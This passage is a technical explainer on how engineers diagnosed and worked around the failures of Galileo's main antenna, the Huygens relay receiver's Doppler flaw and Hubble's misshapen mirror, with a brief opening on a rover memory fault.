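This lasted three months. Only Bank 7 of the flash memory's seven banks had failed to accept data, so JPL changed the software to avoid that bank and reformatted the memory on 20 March 2015. JPL's *Rover Amnesia Event Follows Latest Memory Reformatting* (2015) reports no restarts in the first week, compared with several a day before December. But five days after the reformatting, the flash had a brief lapse that the team called an amnesia event. Engineers could not trace many of the earlier errors to a particular bank, so they had not found a root cause for the full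 set of problems and could only wait to see whether the workaround would last.

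## How did Galileo explore Jupiter with its main antenna stuck?

Galileo, JPL's Jupiter orbiter, was meant to send nearly all its scientific data home through its main antenna, but the antenna jammed partly open in April 1991, more than four years before the spacecraft reached Jupiter. Engineers tried for 20 months to free it and failed. Meanwhile, they redesigned the mission around a much smaller antenna, and Galileo began orbiting Jupiter in December 1995.

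### An umbrella with 18 ribs

Galileo's high-gain antenna was a dish 4.8 metres across, so it had to be folded to fit into the Space Shuttle's cargo bay. Its 18 ribs closed around a central mast like those of an umbrella and held a mesh of gold-plated wire. To open the antenna, two electric motors at the base turned a long screw, which moved a ring along the antenna's axis. Rods attached to the ring pushed the ribs outwards until the mesh stretched tight. Full opening took 25 turns of the screw.

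The ribs also had to survive the shaking of launch. *The Galileo High Gain Antenna Deployment Anomaly*, JPL engineer Johnson's account of the investigation, describes how a spoke pulled each rib towards the mast with a force of 378 newtons, about the weight of 38 kilograms. Two titanium pins halfway along the rib took this force. One pin sat in a cone-shaped socket and the other in a V-shaped groove, both made of a nickel alloy, and the pins were coated with dry lubricant. After launch a central mechanism released all 18 spokes, so the pins should have slid out as soon as the motors pushed.

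Controllers left the antenna folded behind a sunshade for the first 18 months because Galileo first flew towards the Sun. Nilsen and Jansma explain in *Galileo's Rocky Road to Jupiter* that NASA stopped carrying liquid-fuelled upper stages on the Shuttle after the loss of Challenger in 1986. The solid-fuelled replacement was too weak to send Galileo straight to Jupiter, so the craft gained speed by flying past Venus once and Earth twice.

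On 11 April 1991, Galileo's computers switched on the two motors that were meant to open its main antenna. This should have taken 165 seconds with both motors running, or about 330 seconds with only one. The motors stalled after 56 seconds. They stayed on for the programmed eight minutes, but the signal that the antenna had opened never came.

### How engineers found the stuck ribs

Engineers had to work out the antenna's shape from instruments meant for other jobs. A sensor that measured the Sun's angle lost part of its view at one point in each rotation of the spacecraft. Only one rib could cast a shadow there, and the amount of shadow indicated that the rib had opened about 35 degrees.

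The motor current at first seemed to conflict with the other evidence. In a motor of this type, the current depends on the load, and the load determines the speed, so the team could add up the speed over time to count the turns of the screw. They counted just over five out of 25. If all the ribs had moved together, five turns would have opened them by no more than 11 degrees.

Both readings could be right only if the antenna had opened lopsidedly. The team tried arrangements on a spare antenna at JPL and got the best match by holding three ribs closed on one side, which let the rib opposite swing out to 35 degrees. This also explained why Galileo had begun to wobble more, and why its spin had slowed by less than a full opening would have caused. (A spinning craft slows as its mass moves outwards, as a skater does with arms extended.)

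Four possible explanations for the stuck ribs remained after a first review. The sunshade could have snagged the mesh, the drive could have jammed, the ribs could have caught at their tips, or the pins could have stuck in their sockets. In tests on the spare antenna, no way of tangling the sunshade held the ribs closed. Technicians had sealed the area around the drive before several successful test openings, so damage there was unlikely. For the ribs to have caught at their tips, the fittings there would have had to break after the last test. A rib held only at its tip would also have bent, so the load on the motors would have risen more slowly than it did.

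That left the pins. Friction could hold them only if the coefficient of friction (the force needed to slide two surfaces, divided by the force pressing them together) exceeded one, which is very high. Meltzer (2007), in *Mission to Jupiter*, NASA's history of the project, reports that NASA's Lewis Research Center measured a coefficient of 0.04 for the lubricated pins in a vacuum.

Johnson traces the loss of that lubricant to the years before launch. Pins taken from the spare antenna's V-shaped grooves had flat spots, because the pressure there was about five times what the coating could bear. The flight antenna probably suffered the same damage the first time technicians folded it tightly. Trucks then carried it across the United States four times: from its maker in Florida to JPL, to the launch site in Florida for a planned 1986 launch, back to JPL after the Challenger accident, and to Florida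 again. The container held it sideways by its base, so the ribs at the top and bottom rubbed most. Vibration tests at JPL shook the same ribs in the same direction.

All this rubbing took place in air, where, according to Meltzer, the lubricant wore out about a thousand times faster than in a vacuum. By launch the metal was probably bare at the points of contact. In air, bare titanium quickly forms an oxide layer, and in the Lewis tests its friction coefficient never exceeded 0.35, too little to hold a rib closed. In a vacuum the layer cannot re-form once rubbing has removed it. Galileo's upper-stage rocket shook the pins in space, and Johnson concludes that the bare surfaces then galled, tearing and sticking to each other. The Lewis tests produced coefficients above one under these conditions.

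Because ribs were stuck on only one side, the load on the drive screw was off-centre. In tests, this jammed the ball bearings in the nut that travelled along the screw and used up more than half of the motors' turning force, leaving too little to pull out the last three ribs.

The spin sensor had recorded a jolt eight seconds into the attempt. The team at first doubted that a rib breaking free had caused it, because the load on the motors rose at that moment, when a release should have reduced it. Johnson's final account explains the rise. Several ribs around the antenna were stuck at the start, and most of them broke free. The ribs that remained stuck were all on one side, which made the screw begin to bind.

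This explanation is still an inference, since nobody could inspect the antenna. Meltzer mentions that the pins might also have bent during the opening attempt. But Johnson's sequence explains why the antenna had opened more than 60 times on the ground (Los Angeles Times, 1995). JPL had even opened it in a vacuum chamber, but without first shaking the pins in that vacuum, so the test did not reproduce the full sequence.

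Galileo's antenna was a modified version of the design used on NASA's Tracking and Data Relay Satellites. By the end of 1993, ten of the satellites' antennas had opened in orbit. Those antennas had no V-shaped grooves, and their spokes pulled only about a third as hard as Galileo's. All but the first two also received freshly lubricated pins shortly before launch and travelled to the launch site by air.

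### Twenty months of turning, swinging and hammering

Engineers could not close the antenna and try again, because Galileo's wiring did not allow the motors to run backwards and people had to roll up the mesh by hand to stop it snagging. Trials on the spare also showed that each closing and reopening roughened the drive, so a second attempt would have had less force than the first.

The team first tried to free the antenna by heating and cooling it. Turning the craft towards the Sun and then away from it made the mast expand and shrink more than the ribs, which might gradually work the pins out. A computer model predicted that this would succeed after four to six cycles, but seven cycles had no effect.

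Engineers then tried to jar the main antenna loose. Galileo carried a second low-gain antenna on an arm about two metres long, which could swing through 145 degrees before it hit a stop. They swung it against the stop six times, but the main antenna stayed stuck. According to the project's *Galileo FAQ*, they also raised the craft's spin in 1992 from its usual 3.15 revolutions per minute to 10.5. Outward force grows with the square of the spin rate, so this multiplied the pull on the main antenna's ribs by about 11. Spinning much faster risked damaging the long magnetometer boom, which might have torn off at about 13.5 revolutions per minute.

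The most promising method was "hammering", switching the motors rapidly on and off. At the right frequency, the springiness of the gears let the motors deliver 40% more turning force than steady running. On the spare antenna, this drove the screw one and a half turns past the point where it had stalled. Petrich (1993), in *What Progress in Opening Up Galileo's Antenna?*, quotes JPL's report of the attempt on 29 December 1992, when controllers warmed the craft for 20 hours and then sent 2,160 pulses. The screw gained about one turn, for a total of 6.4, but no rib came free. Another 900 pulses in a later session hardly moved it.

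Hammering did show that the pins were holding the ribs, because it bent the ribs far enough to pull their tips out of the end fittings. By September 1994 engineers had pulsed the motors more than 15,000 times, and they planned a last attempt for March 1996.

They also considered using the dish half-open, but measurements suggested it would be only 1 decibel, or about 26%, better than the low-gain antenna. Statman (1994), in *Optimizing the Galileo Space Communication Link*, adds that the dish's lopsided shape made the signal strength vary too much for reliable use.

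Galileo's project manager, William O'Neil, had a fallback ready well before the campaign to open the main antenna ended. In 1992 he described a mission that would use the low-gain antenna if the main one stayed shut, and JPL committed to that plan in March 1993. The project had considered launching a relay satellite but dropped the idea for lack of time and money.

### From 10 bits per second to 160

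The high-gain antenna was designed to send up to 134,400 bits per second from Jupiter. The low-gain antenna had a wide beam, so very little of its signal reached Earth, and without changes it could send only about 10 bits per second. The difference was a factor of about 13,000, or 41 decibels (ten times the base-10 logarithm of the ratio).

Engineers could not fit Galileo with a stronger transmitter, but they could collect more of its signal on Earth, lose less of it to noise, and make each bit carry more information.

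**Arraying** uses a computer to line up and add together recordings of the same signal from several ground antennas. The signal builds up because it is the same in each recording, while the noise partly cancels because it differs from one antenna to the next. The benefit is roughly proportional to the total collecting area. A 34-metre dish adds about 24% to the area of a 70-metre dish, and the 64-metre radio telescope at Parkes in Australia adds about 84%. Nilsen and Jansma put the overall gain at a factor of 2.5, which takes several large dishes at once, and a failure at any of them weakens the link.

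Every receiver adds its own noise, which engineers express as a temperature. Galileo was visible mainly from the southern hemisphere, so JPL modified the 70-metre antenna at Canberra and cut its noise from 15.6 to 12.5 kelvin, a factor of 1.25.

JPL's new ground receivers could follow Galileo's signal without a carrier, the steady tone that normally uses part of a transmitter's power to help the receiver find and follow the signal. Pham, Shambayati and colleagues (1994), in *Tracking the Galileo Spacecraft With the DSCC Galileo Telemetry Prototype*, tested a prototype on the spacecraft in March 1994, with a 70-metre and a 34-metre antenna in California. Because Galileo was still closer than it would be at Jupiter, they added artificial noise to imitate the weaker signal. In its normal mode that day, Galileo used a modulation angle of 58 degrees, which puts sin²(58°), or 72%, of the power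 into data. Putting all the power into data increases the data power by a factor of 1 / 0.72, or 1.39.

Galileo could send data faster if the ground could correct more errors, so engineers strengthened its error-correcting code. The hardware already used a (7,1/2) convolutional code. For each bit of data, the encoder sends two symbols calculated from that bit and the six before it, and the decoder looks for the message that best fits the noisy symbols it receives. The new code, (14,1/4), sends four symbols for each bit and calculates them from 14 bits, so the decoder is much less likely to mistake a false message for the true one. Engineers could not bypass the hardware encoder, so they put a software encoder in front of it, and the two together produced the (14,1/4) code.

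JPL then improved the second layer of protection, a Reed-Solomon code, which adds check bytes to each block of data and uses them to correct errors. Some blocks got more check bytes than others. The decoder can repair the best-protected blocks first, then run the convolutional decoder again with their bits fixed. The known bits help it decode uncertain bits nearby, so it may now be able to repair blocks that failed the first time. Statman puts the gain from the longer code alone at about 1.2 decibels and the total at about 1.8, a factor of 1.51.

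Galileo's computers had less than a megabyte of memory, so JPL needed a simple way to compress pictures and chose the integer cosine transform. This method uses whole-number arithmetic to describe a picture as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns, then saves space by storing the less important patterns roughly or leaving them out. Some detail is permanently lost, which is why earlier deep-space missions had avoided such methods, but Galileo's scientists judged pictures compressed by as much as ten to one to be acceptable.

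Starting from 10 bits per second, the gains multiply as follows.

| Change | Gain in decibels | Factor | Resulting rate (bits per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-gain antenna, unchanged | – | – | 10 |
| Arrayed antennas | 4.0 | 2.5 | 25 |
| Quieter receiver at Canberra | 0.97 | 1.25 | 31 |
| No carrier | 1.4 | 1.39 | 43 |
| Stronger coding | 1.8 | 1.51 | 66 |
| Picture compression, at best | 10 | 10 | 660 (equivalent) |

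The last row is an equivalent rate, since Galileo would still send 66 bits per second but each would do the work of ten.

### Reconciling the published figures

Published figures for the improved link vary widely, partly because they assume different starting rates. JPL's status report *This Week on Galileo 2-8 October 2000* (SpaceRef, 2000) gives the antenna's original maximum at Jupiter as 16 bits per second, not 10. Both figures can be right, because Jupiter is about one and a half times as far from Earth at its farthest as at its closest, and signal strength falls with the square of the distance. A link that carries 16 bits per second at the closest point would carry about 7 at the farthest, so 10 is a reasonable middle value.

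The same report attributes a factor of about ten to the ground stations and another ten to compression. Ten times 16 is 160, the highest of the eight transmission rates that George, Kunstmann and colleagues list in *Galileo System Design for Orbital Operations*. The lowest was 8. The four radio gains in the table multiply to only 6.6, which leaves a factor of about 1.5 unexplained. Some of it probably came from changing the rate several times a day as Galileo rose and set over each station, since a fixed rate has to suit the worst moment. The coding gain may also be larger than the table shows, because Statman measures it against a standard two-layer code, while the 10-bit mode in the 1994 test used only one layer.

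Nilsen and Jansma give much higher figures of about 300 bits per second before improved coding and compression and 4,500 afterwards. The first is nearly twice the craft's fastest transmission rate of 160 bits per second, and the second would need 28-to-one compression even at that rate. The 4,500 figure might include data that the instruments edited out before transmission, but 1,600 is easier to support as a rate for pictures. Even 1,600 bits per second was 84 times slower than the original plan.

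### Sending slowly between encounters

Galileo gathered most of its data in about a week around each close pass of a moon, then coasted for weeks. The original link would have been idle for much of that time. Under the new plan, Galileo recorded each encounter on tape and sent the data to Earth during the rest of the orbit.

The tape held about 100 megabytes, or 800 million bits. At 134,400 bits per second, Galileo could have sent all of it in about 100 minutes. At 100 bits per second, that would have taken 93 days, far too long for a tour with ten encounters in about 18 months. Compressing everything tenfold would have cut the time to a little over nine days, but much of the data shrank less, so teams still had to decide what to leave out. *Galileo mission planning for Low Gain Antenna based operations* describes how they divided the transmission time among 11 instruments, engineering and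 navigation, and the tape among the ten encounters, without knowing exactly how well the data would compress.

Galileo had to transmit almost continuously, so NASA's largest antennas had to track it around the clock for nearly two years. A short gap in compressed data can spoil much of what follows, so the ground stations recorded the raw signal before trying to decode it. Engineers could then process a bad stretch again with different settings.

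### New software and a stuck tape

The new software could not all fit into Galileo's memory at once, so JPL sent it in stages. The first update, in 1995, was small. It ensured that Galileo could store the data from its probe, a capsule that would enter Jupiter's atmosphere on arrival day, and send them later through the low-gain antenna. (Ten years later it was a receiver that threatened the data from the Huygens probe at Titan, and a change of flight path that saved them.)

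The second update replaced all of the main computer's software and reprogrammed eight of the 11 instruments. The old software gave each instrument fixed slots in the transmission, which would have wasted capacity once compression made the amount of data unpredictable. The new software sorted data into packets of varying size and held them in a 70-kilobyte buffer until the transmitter was ready, while urgent engineering data went through a separate small buffer. George and colleagues simulated a whole orbit to check that the larger buffer would not overflow, because the signal delay of nearly an hour meant the craft had to manage it without help from Earth.

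Galileo had only one tape recorder, which its designers had intended as a backup. On 11 October 1995, eight weeks before arrival, controllers told the recorder to rewind after it had recorded a picture of Jupiter, and it did not stop. Two weeks later, engineers found that the tape had stuck to one of the recorder's heads while the drive kept turning and rubbing one spot on the tape. They wound the tape forward to bury the damaged stretch under several layers on the reel, and never used that stretch again. The new software set the end of the tape at a different point. While part of the team investigated, others began redesigning the mission to work without a recorder.

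On 7 December 1995 the probe sent data for nearly an hour and descended to a pressure 23 times that at Earth's surface, more than twice its target. Galileo stored the data and entered orbit. The following spring JPL spent several weeks sending the second update, which Nilsen and Jansma call the first complete reload of flight software on a deep-space mission.

*Project Galileo Completing Its Primary Mission* (O'Neil, Erickson and colleagues, 1997) reports that during the tour, fault protection locked the tape recorder one day before the first scheduled recording at a Europa encounter, because the new markers were slightly out of place. The team restored it with an hour to spare. By 1997 the team also had software that could take a few pictures without the recorder.

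Nilsen and Jansma consider time the project's most valuable resource. Nearly 56 months passed between the failed opening and arrival, and the final software came months after that. This let JPL try to free the antenna while designing the alternative, and test new receivers on the craft itself. The Challenger accident had led to the longer route and to a delay during which JPL doubled Galileo's memory because of a suspected fault in its chips. The longer route and extra memory became essential to the new plan, though the accident had also meant two extra truck journeys for the antenna.

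### What the low-gain mission lost

Galileo's biggest loss was pictures. In 1995 the Los Angeles Times reported that scientists expected about 2,000 lower-quality pictures instead of 50,000. Although that was 4% as many, the mission recovered much more than 4% of its scientific value because the teams kept the observations they cared about most.

The figure usually given for Galileo's success, 70% of its objectives met, was a forecast the project made before the craft reached Jupiter, while it was committing itself to the new plan. Johnson uses the figure in his account of the antenna and cites *Performing the Galileo Jupiter Mission with the Low Gain Antenna (LGA)* (Landano, O'Neil and colleagues, 1993), a paper presented that October. George and colleagues give it as "at least 70 percent" of the original scientific objectives. The figure is a share of objectives, not of data returned, and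 scientists can meet objectives with far less data than they had hoped for. Neither Johnson nor George and colleagues explain how the project calculated it.

Galileo still returned substantial results. By October 1997 it had successfully completed nine of its ten planned encounters, according to O'Neil and colleagues. Its pictures of Europa showed blocks of ice that had broken apart and shifted, strong evidence that liquid water might lie beneath. NASA extended the mission, and Galileo kept sending data slowly. In September 2000 it was still playing back observations from a February flyby of Io, according to Spaceflight Now's *NASA's Galileo spacecraft enroute back towards Jupiter* (2000).

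## How did a change of flight path save the Huygens probe's data?

Huygens was a European Space Agency (ESA) probe that parachuted through the atmosphere of Titan, Saturn's largest moon, on 14 January 2005. NASA's Cassini orbiter carried it to Saturn and relayed its data to Earth. In 2000, while the two craft were still on their way, engineers discovered that Cassini's receiver would lose most of the probe's data. No command from Earth could correct the receiver, so engineers changed Cassini's route past Titan.

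### A relay between two moving craft

Huygens needed a relay because its transmitter was weak. According to Ingenia's *How to land on Titan*, a few very large radio telescopes on Earth could detect its carrier signal but not read the data on it. Cassini therefore had to turn its main antenna away from Earth, record the probe's signal during the descent and then send the recording to Earth. Huygens transmitted on two channels, A and B, so that one could fail without ending the mission.

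Each channel carried 8,192 bits of data a second. Huygens used the same code as Galileo's hardware, which turned each bit into two symbols, so each channel sent 16,384 symbols a second. The symbols modulated a subcarrier of about 131 kilohertz, which in turn modulated the carrier. Channel A's carrier was at 2040 megahertz.

Motion changes all these frequencies. When a transmitter and a receiver approach each other, each wave has a little less distance to cover than the one before, so the waves arrive closer together. This is the Doppler shift. At a closing speed v, every frequency in the signal rises by the same fraction, v / c, where c is the speed of light. Under the original plan, Cassini would have closed on Huygens at about 5.5 kilometres per second:

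v / c = 5.5 / 299,792 = 0.0000183, or 18.3 parts per million (ppm)

- Carrier: 2,040,000,000 Hz × 0.0000183 = about 37,400 Hz
- Data stream: 16,384 symbols per second × 0.0000183 = 0.30 symbols per second

The receiver could follow the carrier's shift because its designers had allowed for it. The danger came from the shift in the symbol rate, which looks far less serious at 0.3 symbols per second. A receiver that kept to the original timing would fall one symbol behind every 3.3 seconds, or about 2,700 symbols over a descent of two and a half hours. Each slip also disturbs the decoding of the symbols around it, which depends on grouping the right symbols together.

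### The test that Boris Smeds argued for

Engineers could not rehearse the relay with Huygens itself during the cruise, since the probe was attached to Cassini, but they could send Cassini an imitation of the probe's signal from Earth. Claudio Sollazzo, who managed Huygens operations, asked for such a test, and Boris Smeds, a radio engineer at ESA's operations centre in Darmstadt, drafted a proposal. ESA's *Modest hero sparks team response* (2005) says that the mission committee at first rejected it as unnecessary. Smeds knew JPL's ground stations from working with JPL on another rescue in 1998, and he found that they already had almost all the equipment he needed. When he resubmitted the proposal six months later, the committee approved it.

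The Space Review's *How Huygens avoided disaster* reports, citing NASA's Cassini programme manager Robert Mitchell, that the approved test plan was to transmit only carrier tones. Smeds wrote a test pattern on his office computer and pressed for a simulation that included the data, which the mission accepted mainly because it was easy to do. Mitchell said the simpler test would never have revealed the fault.

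On 3 and 4 February 2000, NASA's Goldstone station in California sent Cassini a signal imitating the one from Huygens. As ESA's *Doppler shift during S-band test* (2000) explains, the station adjusted the frequency to match what Cassini would receive from Huygens at a closing speed of 5.65 kilometres per second. The receiver worked normally with no Doppler shift. With the mission's shift applied, it still picked up the carrier but lost data. Pérez-Ayúcar, Couzin and colleagues report in *Huygens Radio Link In-Flight Performance* (2005) that many blocks of data arrived displaced by one bit and many others were completely corrupted.

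Some engineers in Europe doubted at first that there was a problem, because the receiver had flown on an earlier satellite. Ground tests on copies of the equipment in Darmstadt that September confirmed the fault. Later measurements showed that the probe's clock ran 5 to 6 ppm fast, which brought the expected total shift to about 24 ppm.

Pérez-Ayúcar and colleagues estimated that, without a fix, Huygens would have lost 80 to 90% of its data. Deutsch (2002), in *Resolving the Cassini/Huygens relay radio anomaly*, wrote of a "nearly complete loss" of the Huygens mission. Richard Horttor, a JPL telecommunications engineer, expected short periods of clear reception between gaps.

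### A synchroniser set for slower data

The fault was in the bit synchroniser, the part of the receiver that determines where one symbol ends and the next begins. *Model of Receiver Design Flaw* (Popken, 2004), written by an ESA engineer who worked on the recovery, gives the most complete explanation.

At 16,384 symbols a second, each symbol lasts 61 microseconds. The synchroniser adds up the signal over a window centred on the expected boundary between two symbols. If the symbols differ and the timing is right, half the window holds a positive signal and half a negative one, and the sum is zero. If the timing is off, the sum is positive or negative, and the synchroniser uses it to correct its clock. In simplified form, Popken's equation for the process is

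λ(next) = λ − K × g(λ) + F

where λ is the timing error as a fraction of a symbol, g(λ) is the error signal, K is the strength of the correction and F is the fractional difference between the incoming rate and the receiver's clock. The timing settles when K × g(λ) equals F, so that each correction cancels the drift since the last one. But g(λ) has a maximum, because a sampling point more than half a symbol late looks early for the next symbol. If F exceeds K times that maximum, the error keeps growing until the synchroniser skips a symbol, and then the process repeats.

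K was too small for Huygens because the receiver's design came from standard spacecraft transponders, which receive commands from Earth at up to 2,000 bits a second. In Popken's formula, K grows with the square of a symbol's duration. At 2,000 symbols a second, each symbol lasts about eight times as long as a Huygens symbol, so K would be more than 60 times larger with the same settings. The design that worked well for commands therefore had very little tolerance at the Huygens rate.

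A stronger signal could reduce the largest shift the synchroniser could follow, because the receiver automatically halved K when the carrier became strong enough and halved it again at a higher level. A plot of this largest shift against signal strength has a sawtooth shape, with a sudden drop at each of these levels.

ESA convened an independent Enquiry Board, which reported in December 2000. The board, as quoted in The Space Review, said that widening the synchroniser's bandwidth by less than 1 hertz would have been more than enough. The original transponder let controllers change the bandwidth by command, but Popken writes that the Huygens version fixed these settings in hardware, probably because its designers saw the flexibility as needless complexity or a risk. He says the repair would have been very easy with the original feature.

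### Why reviews and ground tests missed it

The Enquiry Board traced the flaw to a missing requirement for how much Doppler shift the data stream's timing had to tolerate. The specified tolerance for the subcarrier was wide enough to cover the shift, but the one for the data clock was not. The board found no record of anyone raising this in any ESA, NASA or independent review before launch.

The inherited design also made people less careful. Popken says the jump from 2,000 to 16,000 symbols a second did not prompt anyone to recheck the synchroniser in detail. Development tests varied the carrier frequency but never the symbol rate. They showed that the receiver needed about 2.75 decibels more signal than theory predicted (nearly twice the power), and the project accepted this because the planned flyby gave it plenty of signal to spare. That loss had other causes, so investigating it might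 not have led to the synchroniser.

A more realistic test would have required engineers to take apart some of the communications equipment on the finished spacecraft and then recertify it. Mitchell told The Space Review that budget was a key part of the decision not to do it, since the cost seemed too high for the expected risk. ESA's *Huygens communications package under investigation* (2000) says that verification combined analysis with ground testing and did not isolate this parameter. NASA later titled its own account of the lesson *Test Telecommunications Links End-to-End, and Don't Forget the Doppler*.

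Commercial secrecy may also have played a part. Alenia Spazio, the Italian company that built the radio link, regarded JPL as a competitor and kept the receiver's design confidential. Horttor believed that JPL's engineers would have seen the problem immediately from a circuit diagram. That is hard to test, and NASA staff took part in design reviews where nobody noticed the missing requirement. Horttor acknowledged that NASA could probably have seen the design by signing a non-disclosure agreement, but had not thought it worth the effort. The board recommended that future projects settle access to confidential data at the start, keep requirements traceable, run end-to-end tests and let controllers change more after launch.

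### Fixes that were not enough

In January 2001 ESA and NASA set up the Huygens Recovery Task Force, with about 40 members from the agencies and industry. It needed to know exactly which signals the receiver could handle. ESA's engineers had built a mathematical model of the synchroniser and adjusted it to match the ground tests. A five-day test through Cassini, starting on 31 January, then checked the model against the receiver in flight. Popken stresses that the engineers made the model's predictions before the flight tests that confirmed them, so the agreement did not come from fitting the model to the flight data.

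One idea was to have Huygens transmit packets of zeros among its measurements. The synchroniser gets timing information only when neighbouring symbols differ, which happens about half the time with ordinary data. The probe's encoder turned a long run of zeros into alternating symbols. If half the stream consisted of zeros, the share of neighbouring symbols that differ would rise to about 75%, and K × g(λ) would grow by roughly half. But the zeros would take up half the probe's data capacity.

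The task force also considered a lower data rate, which Sollazzo lists among the ideas that fell short. According to Popken, halving the number of symbols would have solved the problem completely. Leaving out the code that doubled them would have done this, and the signal on the original flyby was strong enough not to need the code, but Huygens's designers had provided no way to turn it off.

### Moving Cassini further from Titan

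The remaining option was to reduce the Doppler shift itself, which depends on how fast the distance between the two craft changes, not on Cassini's total speed. A car on a straight road moves almost directly towards someone standing at the roadside until the last moment. For someone standing far out in a field, the same car at the same speed moves mostly sideways, so its distance changes much more slowly.

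Once Huygens had slowed down in the atmosphere, it was like the person standing still, and Cassini was the car. If Cassini flies in a straight line at speed v, still has a distance x to go to its closest point, and will pass at a distance b, then

closing speed = v × x / √(x² + b²)

The original plan was for Cassini to pass about 1,200 kilometres from Titan. With b that small, the square root is almost equal to x and the closing speed is almost equal to v. The table compares that distance with the new one of about 60,000 kilometres, using a speed of 5.6 kilometres per second for both. The figures don't include the effects of gravity bending Cassini's path or the drift of the probe's clock.

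| Time before closest approach | Shift at 1,200 km | Shift at 60,000 km |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 18.7 ppm | 10.4 ppm |
| 1 hour | 18.6 ppm | 5.9 ppm |
| 30 minutes | 18.5 ppm | 3.1 ppm |

The Doppler shift is zero at closest approach on either path, but on the original path it would have stayed near its maximum until the last few minutes. Ideally, Cassini's closest approach would have come halfway through a relay of about three hours. The probe's antenna did not radiate equally well in all directions, so the planners had to put closest approach at least 2.1 hours after the probe's arrival, which made the shift greatest at the start.

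Distance also weakened the signal, which partly helped by keeping the receiver from halving K a second time. But if the signal had become too weak, the receiver would have read one symbol as another. Radio engineers usually worry only about a signal being too weak, but the planners had to keep this one between an upper and a lower limit throughout the descent.

Cassini still had to make dozens of other flybys over its four-year tour, and replanning them all would have been far too expensive. *Cassini tour redesign for the Huygens mission* (Strange, Goodson and Hahn, 2002) describes how the navigators instead shortened the first two orbits and inserted an extra 32-day orbit at the beginning, moving the probe's arrival from November 2004 to 14 January 2005. Cassini would release Huygens on 25 December and rejoin its original route in mid-February. When the agencies approved the plan, ESA (2001)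 reported that the change would use about a quarter of the fuel reserve expected at the end of the tour. Cassini had this fuel to spare because its accurate navigation had required less fuel for course corrections than planned.

The plan included two smaller measures. Nobody could command Huygens after its release, so preset timers would switch on its equipment four hours before entry to warm it. The warmth would slow the clock that set the data rate, offsetting part of the remaining Doppler shift. Cassini would also continuously command the receiver to stay in a mode meant for signals without Doppler shift.

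Engineers rehearsed the new descent by varying the power and data rate of a test signal from Goldstone. In one of the later relay tests, the receiver lost or could not decode ten blocks of data (0.28%), according to *Die Huygens-Mission und das Doppler-Problem* (Popken, 2005).

### One channel received, one lost

On 14 January 2005 channel B delivered every block of data that Huygens sent on it from the start of transmission until three minutes after landing, when the planned mission ended. The probe kept transmitting, and Cassini recorded about 70 more minutes from the surface before setting below Titan's horizon. Some of the last data were lost as the signal faded. Pérez-Ayúcar and colleagues found that the frequency offset had followed their predictions closely. Early in the descent, when the offset mattered most, it was about 1.5 ppm lower than expected, probably because the clock was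 warmer than they had predicted.

Channel A returned no data because nobody had included the command to switch on the ultra-stable oscillator, a very precise frequency source that the channel's receiver on Cassini relied on. *Scientists elated with quality of data from Huygens* (Harwood, 2005) described the omission as apparently a human error. Most of the science survived because the two channels carried much of the same data, although having two channels had not protected against the synchroniser flaw, which was in both receivers. The camera had divided its pictures between the channels, so the mission lost hundreds of images.

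The Doppler Wind Experiment lost all its main data. It was meant to measure Titan's winds from small changes in the frequency of channel A's carrier as the wind pushed the probe sideways, and it needed the precise oscillator to detect them. But radio telescopes on Earth, though unable to read the probe's data, had been tracking its carrier, whose frequency shifts could also be used to measure the wind. The Planetary Society's *Huygens blog* reported that the team expected to meet its goals with the telescope recordings, though ESA's science director warned that this would take "an enormous amount of work". Radio astronomers also compared recordings from widely separated telescopes to follow the probe's position. In 2008 JIVE, a European radio astronomy institute, delivered a final report to ESA that reconstructed the probe's path and Titan's north–south winds.

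## How did astronauts correct Hubble's faulty mirror in orbit?

The Hubble Space Telescope went into orbit from the Space Shuttle in April 1990 with a main mirror of the wrong shape. As with the Huygens receiver, the fault dated from manufacture and no command could remove it. But Hubble orbited only about 600 kilometres above Earth, and NASA had designed it for astronauts to visit. In December 1993 a shuttle crew left the main mirror unchanged and installed a new camera and a set of small mirrors that cancelled the error.

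### A mirror two micrometres too flat

Hubble's primary mirror, 2.4 metres across, reflects light to a smaller secondary mirror, which sends it back through a hole in the primary to the instruments. A star's image is sharp only if its light from every part of the primary meets at the same point. With spherical aberration, light reflected from the mirror's edge and light reflected near its centre focus at different distances, so the star looks blurred wherever engineers put the detector.

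Mirrors shaped like part of a sphere have this defect, and opticians remove it by polishing extra glass from the outer parts. On Hubble's primary they removed too much. NASA's *The Hubble Space Telescope Optical Systems Failure Report* (1990), by a board under JPL's director, Lew Allen, gives the size of the error as a change in the conic constant, a number that describes how far the mirror's curve departs from a sphere. It should have been −1.0023 and was about −1.0132. The resulting error in height at the edge is roughly

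0.0109 × r⁴ / (8R³) = 0.0109 × 1,200⁴ / (8 × 11,040³) = 0.0021 mm

where r is the distance from the centre to the edge and R is the mirror's radius of curvature, both in millimetres. Two micrometres is about a fiftieth of the width of a human hair, but it was ten times the error NASA had allowed. NASA had specified that 70% of a star's light should fall within 0.1 arcseconds of the centre of its image (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). The actual distance was 0.7 arcseconds, so the same light covered an area 49 times larger.

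On 21 May 1990 the New York Times printed an early Hubble image and claimed that its quality had amazed astronomers, according to a lecture published by the Subaru Telescope (2016). A month later Hubble's project manager announced the failure. Engineers had moved and tilted the secondary mirror without improving the image. Both cameras showed the same distortion, so the fault was in the telescope itself. An error in the secondary mirror would also have caused coma, which smears off-centre stars into comet shapes. The team found very little coma, so the error was probably in the primary mirror.

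### How the measuring device went wrong

Perkin-Elmer, a company in Connecticut, made the mirror by repeatedly testing its shape and polishing away the errors. The tests used a null corrector, a set of small mirrors and lenses that bends a test beam so that a correctly shaped mirror reflects it as a sphere would. An interferometer then combined the reflected light with a reference beam to produce a pattern of stripes called fringes. Straight, even fringes meant that the mirror matched the null corrector, which served as the template for the mirror's shape.

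Perkin-Elmer's reflective null corrector had two mirrors and a lens, and their spacing had to be correct to 10 micrometres. Technicians set the lens using a metal rod of known length, finding the rod's end by bouncing a focused beam of light off it. To keep the beam centred, they covered the end with a cap with a small hole. The cap had a non-reflective coating, but some of it had broken away beside the hole. The beam apparently reflected from the bare patch instead of the rod, and the lens ended up 1.3 millimetres too far from the lower mirror, 130 times the permitted error.

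The lens's adjusting screws could not move it that far, so somebody inserted spacers to make room. This should have prompted an inquiry, but the board found no record of one. Nobody measured the spacing again after assembly. The company had designed the device to allow this check, but later lengthened the rod, which then fitted only if technicians took the device apart.

The board had to reconstruct these events because the records were missing. It had good evidence, since the null corrector was still in place and unused, and a 1990 trial with the original equipment showed that the mistake was easy to make. The measured spacing error also explained the size and character of the blur. The template was wrong, and Perkin-Elmer had polished the mirror to match it even more closely than the contract required.

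### Other tests that showed the error

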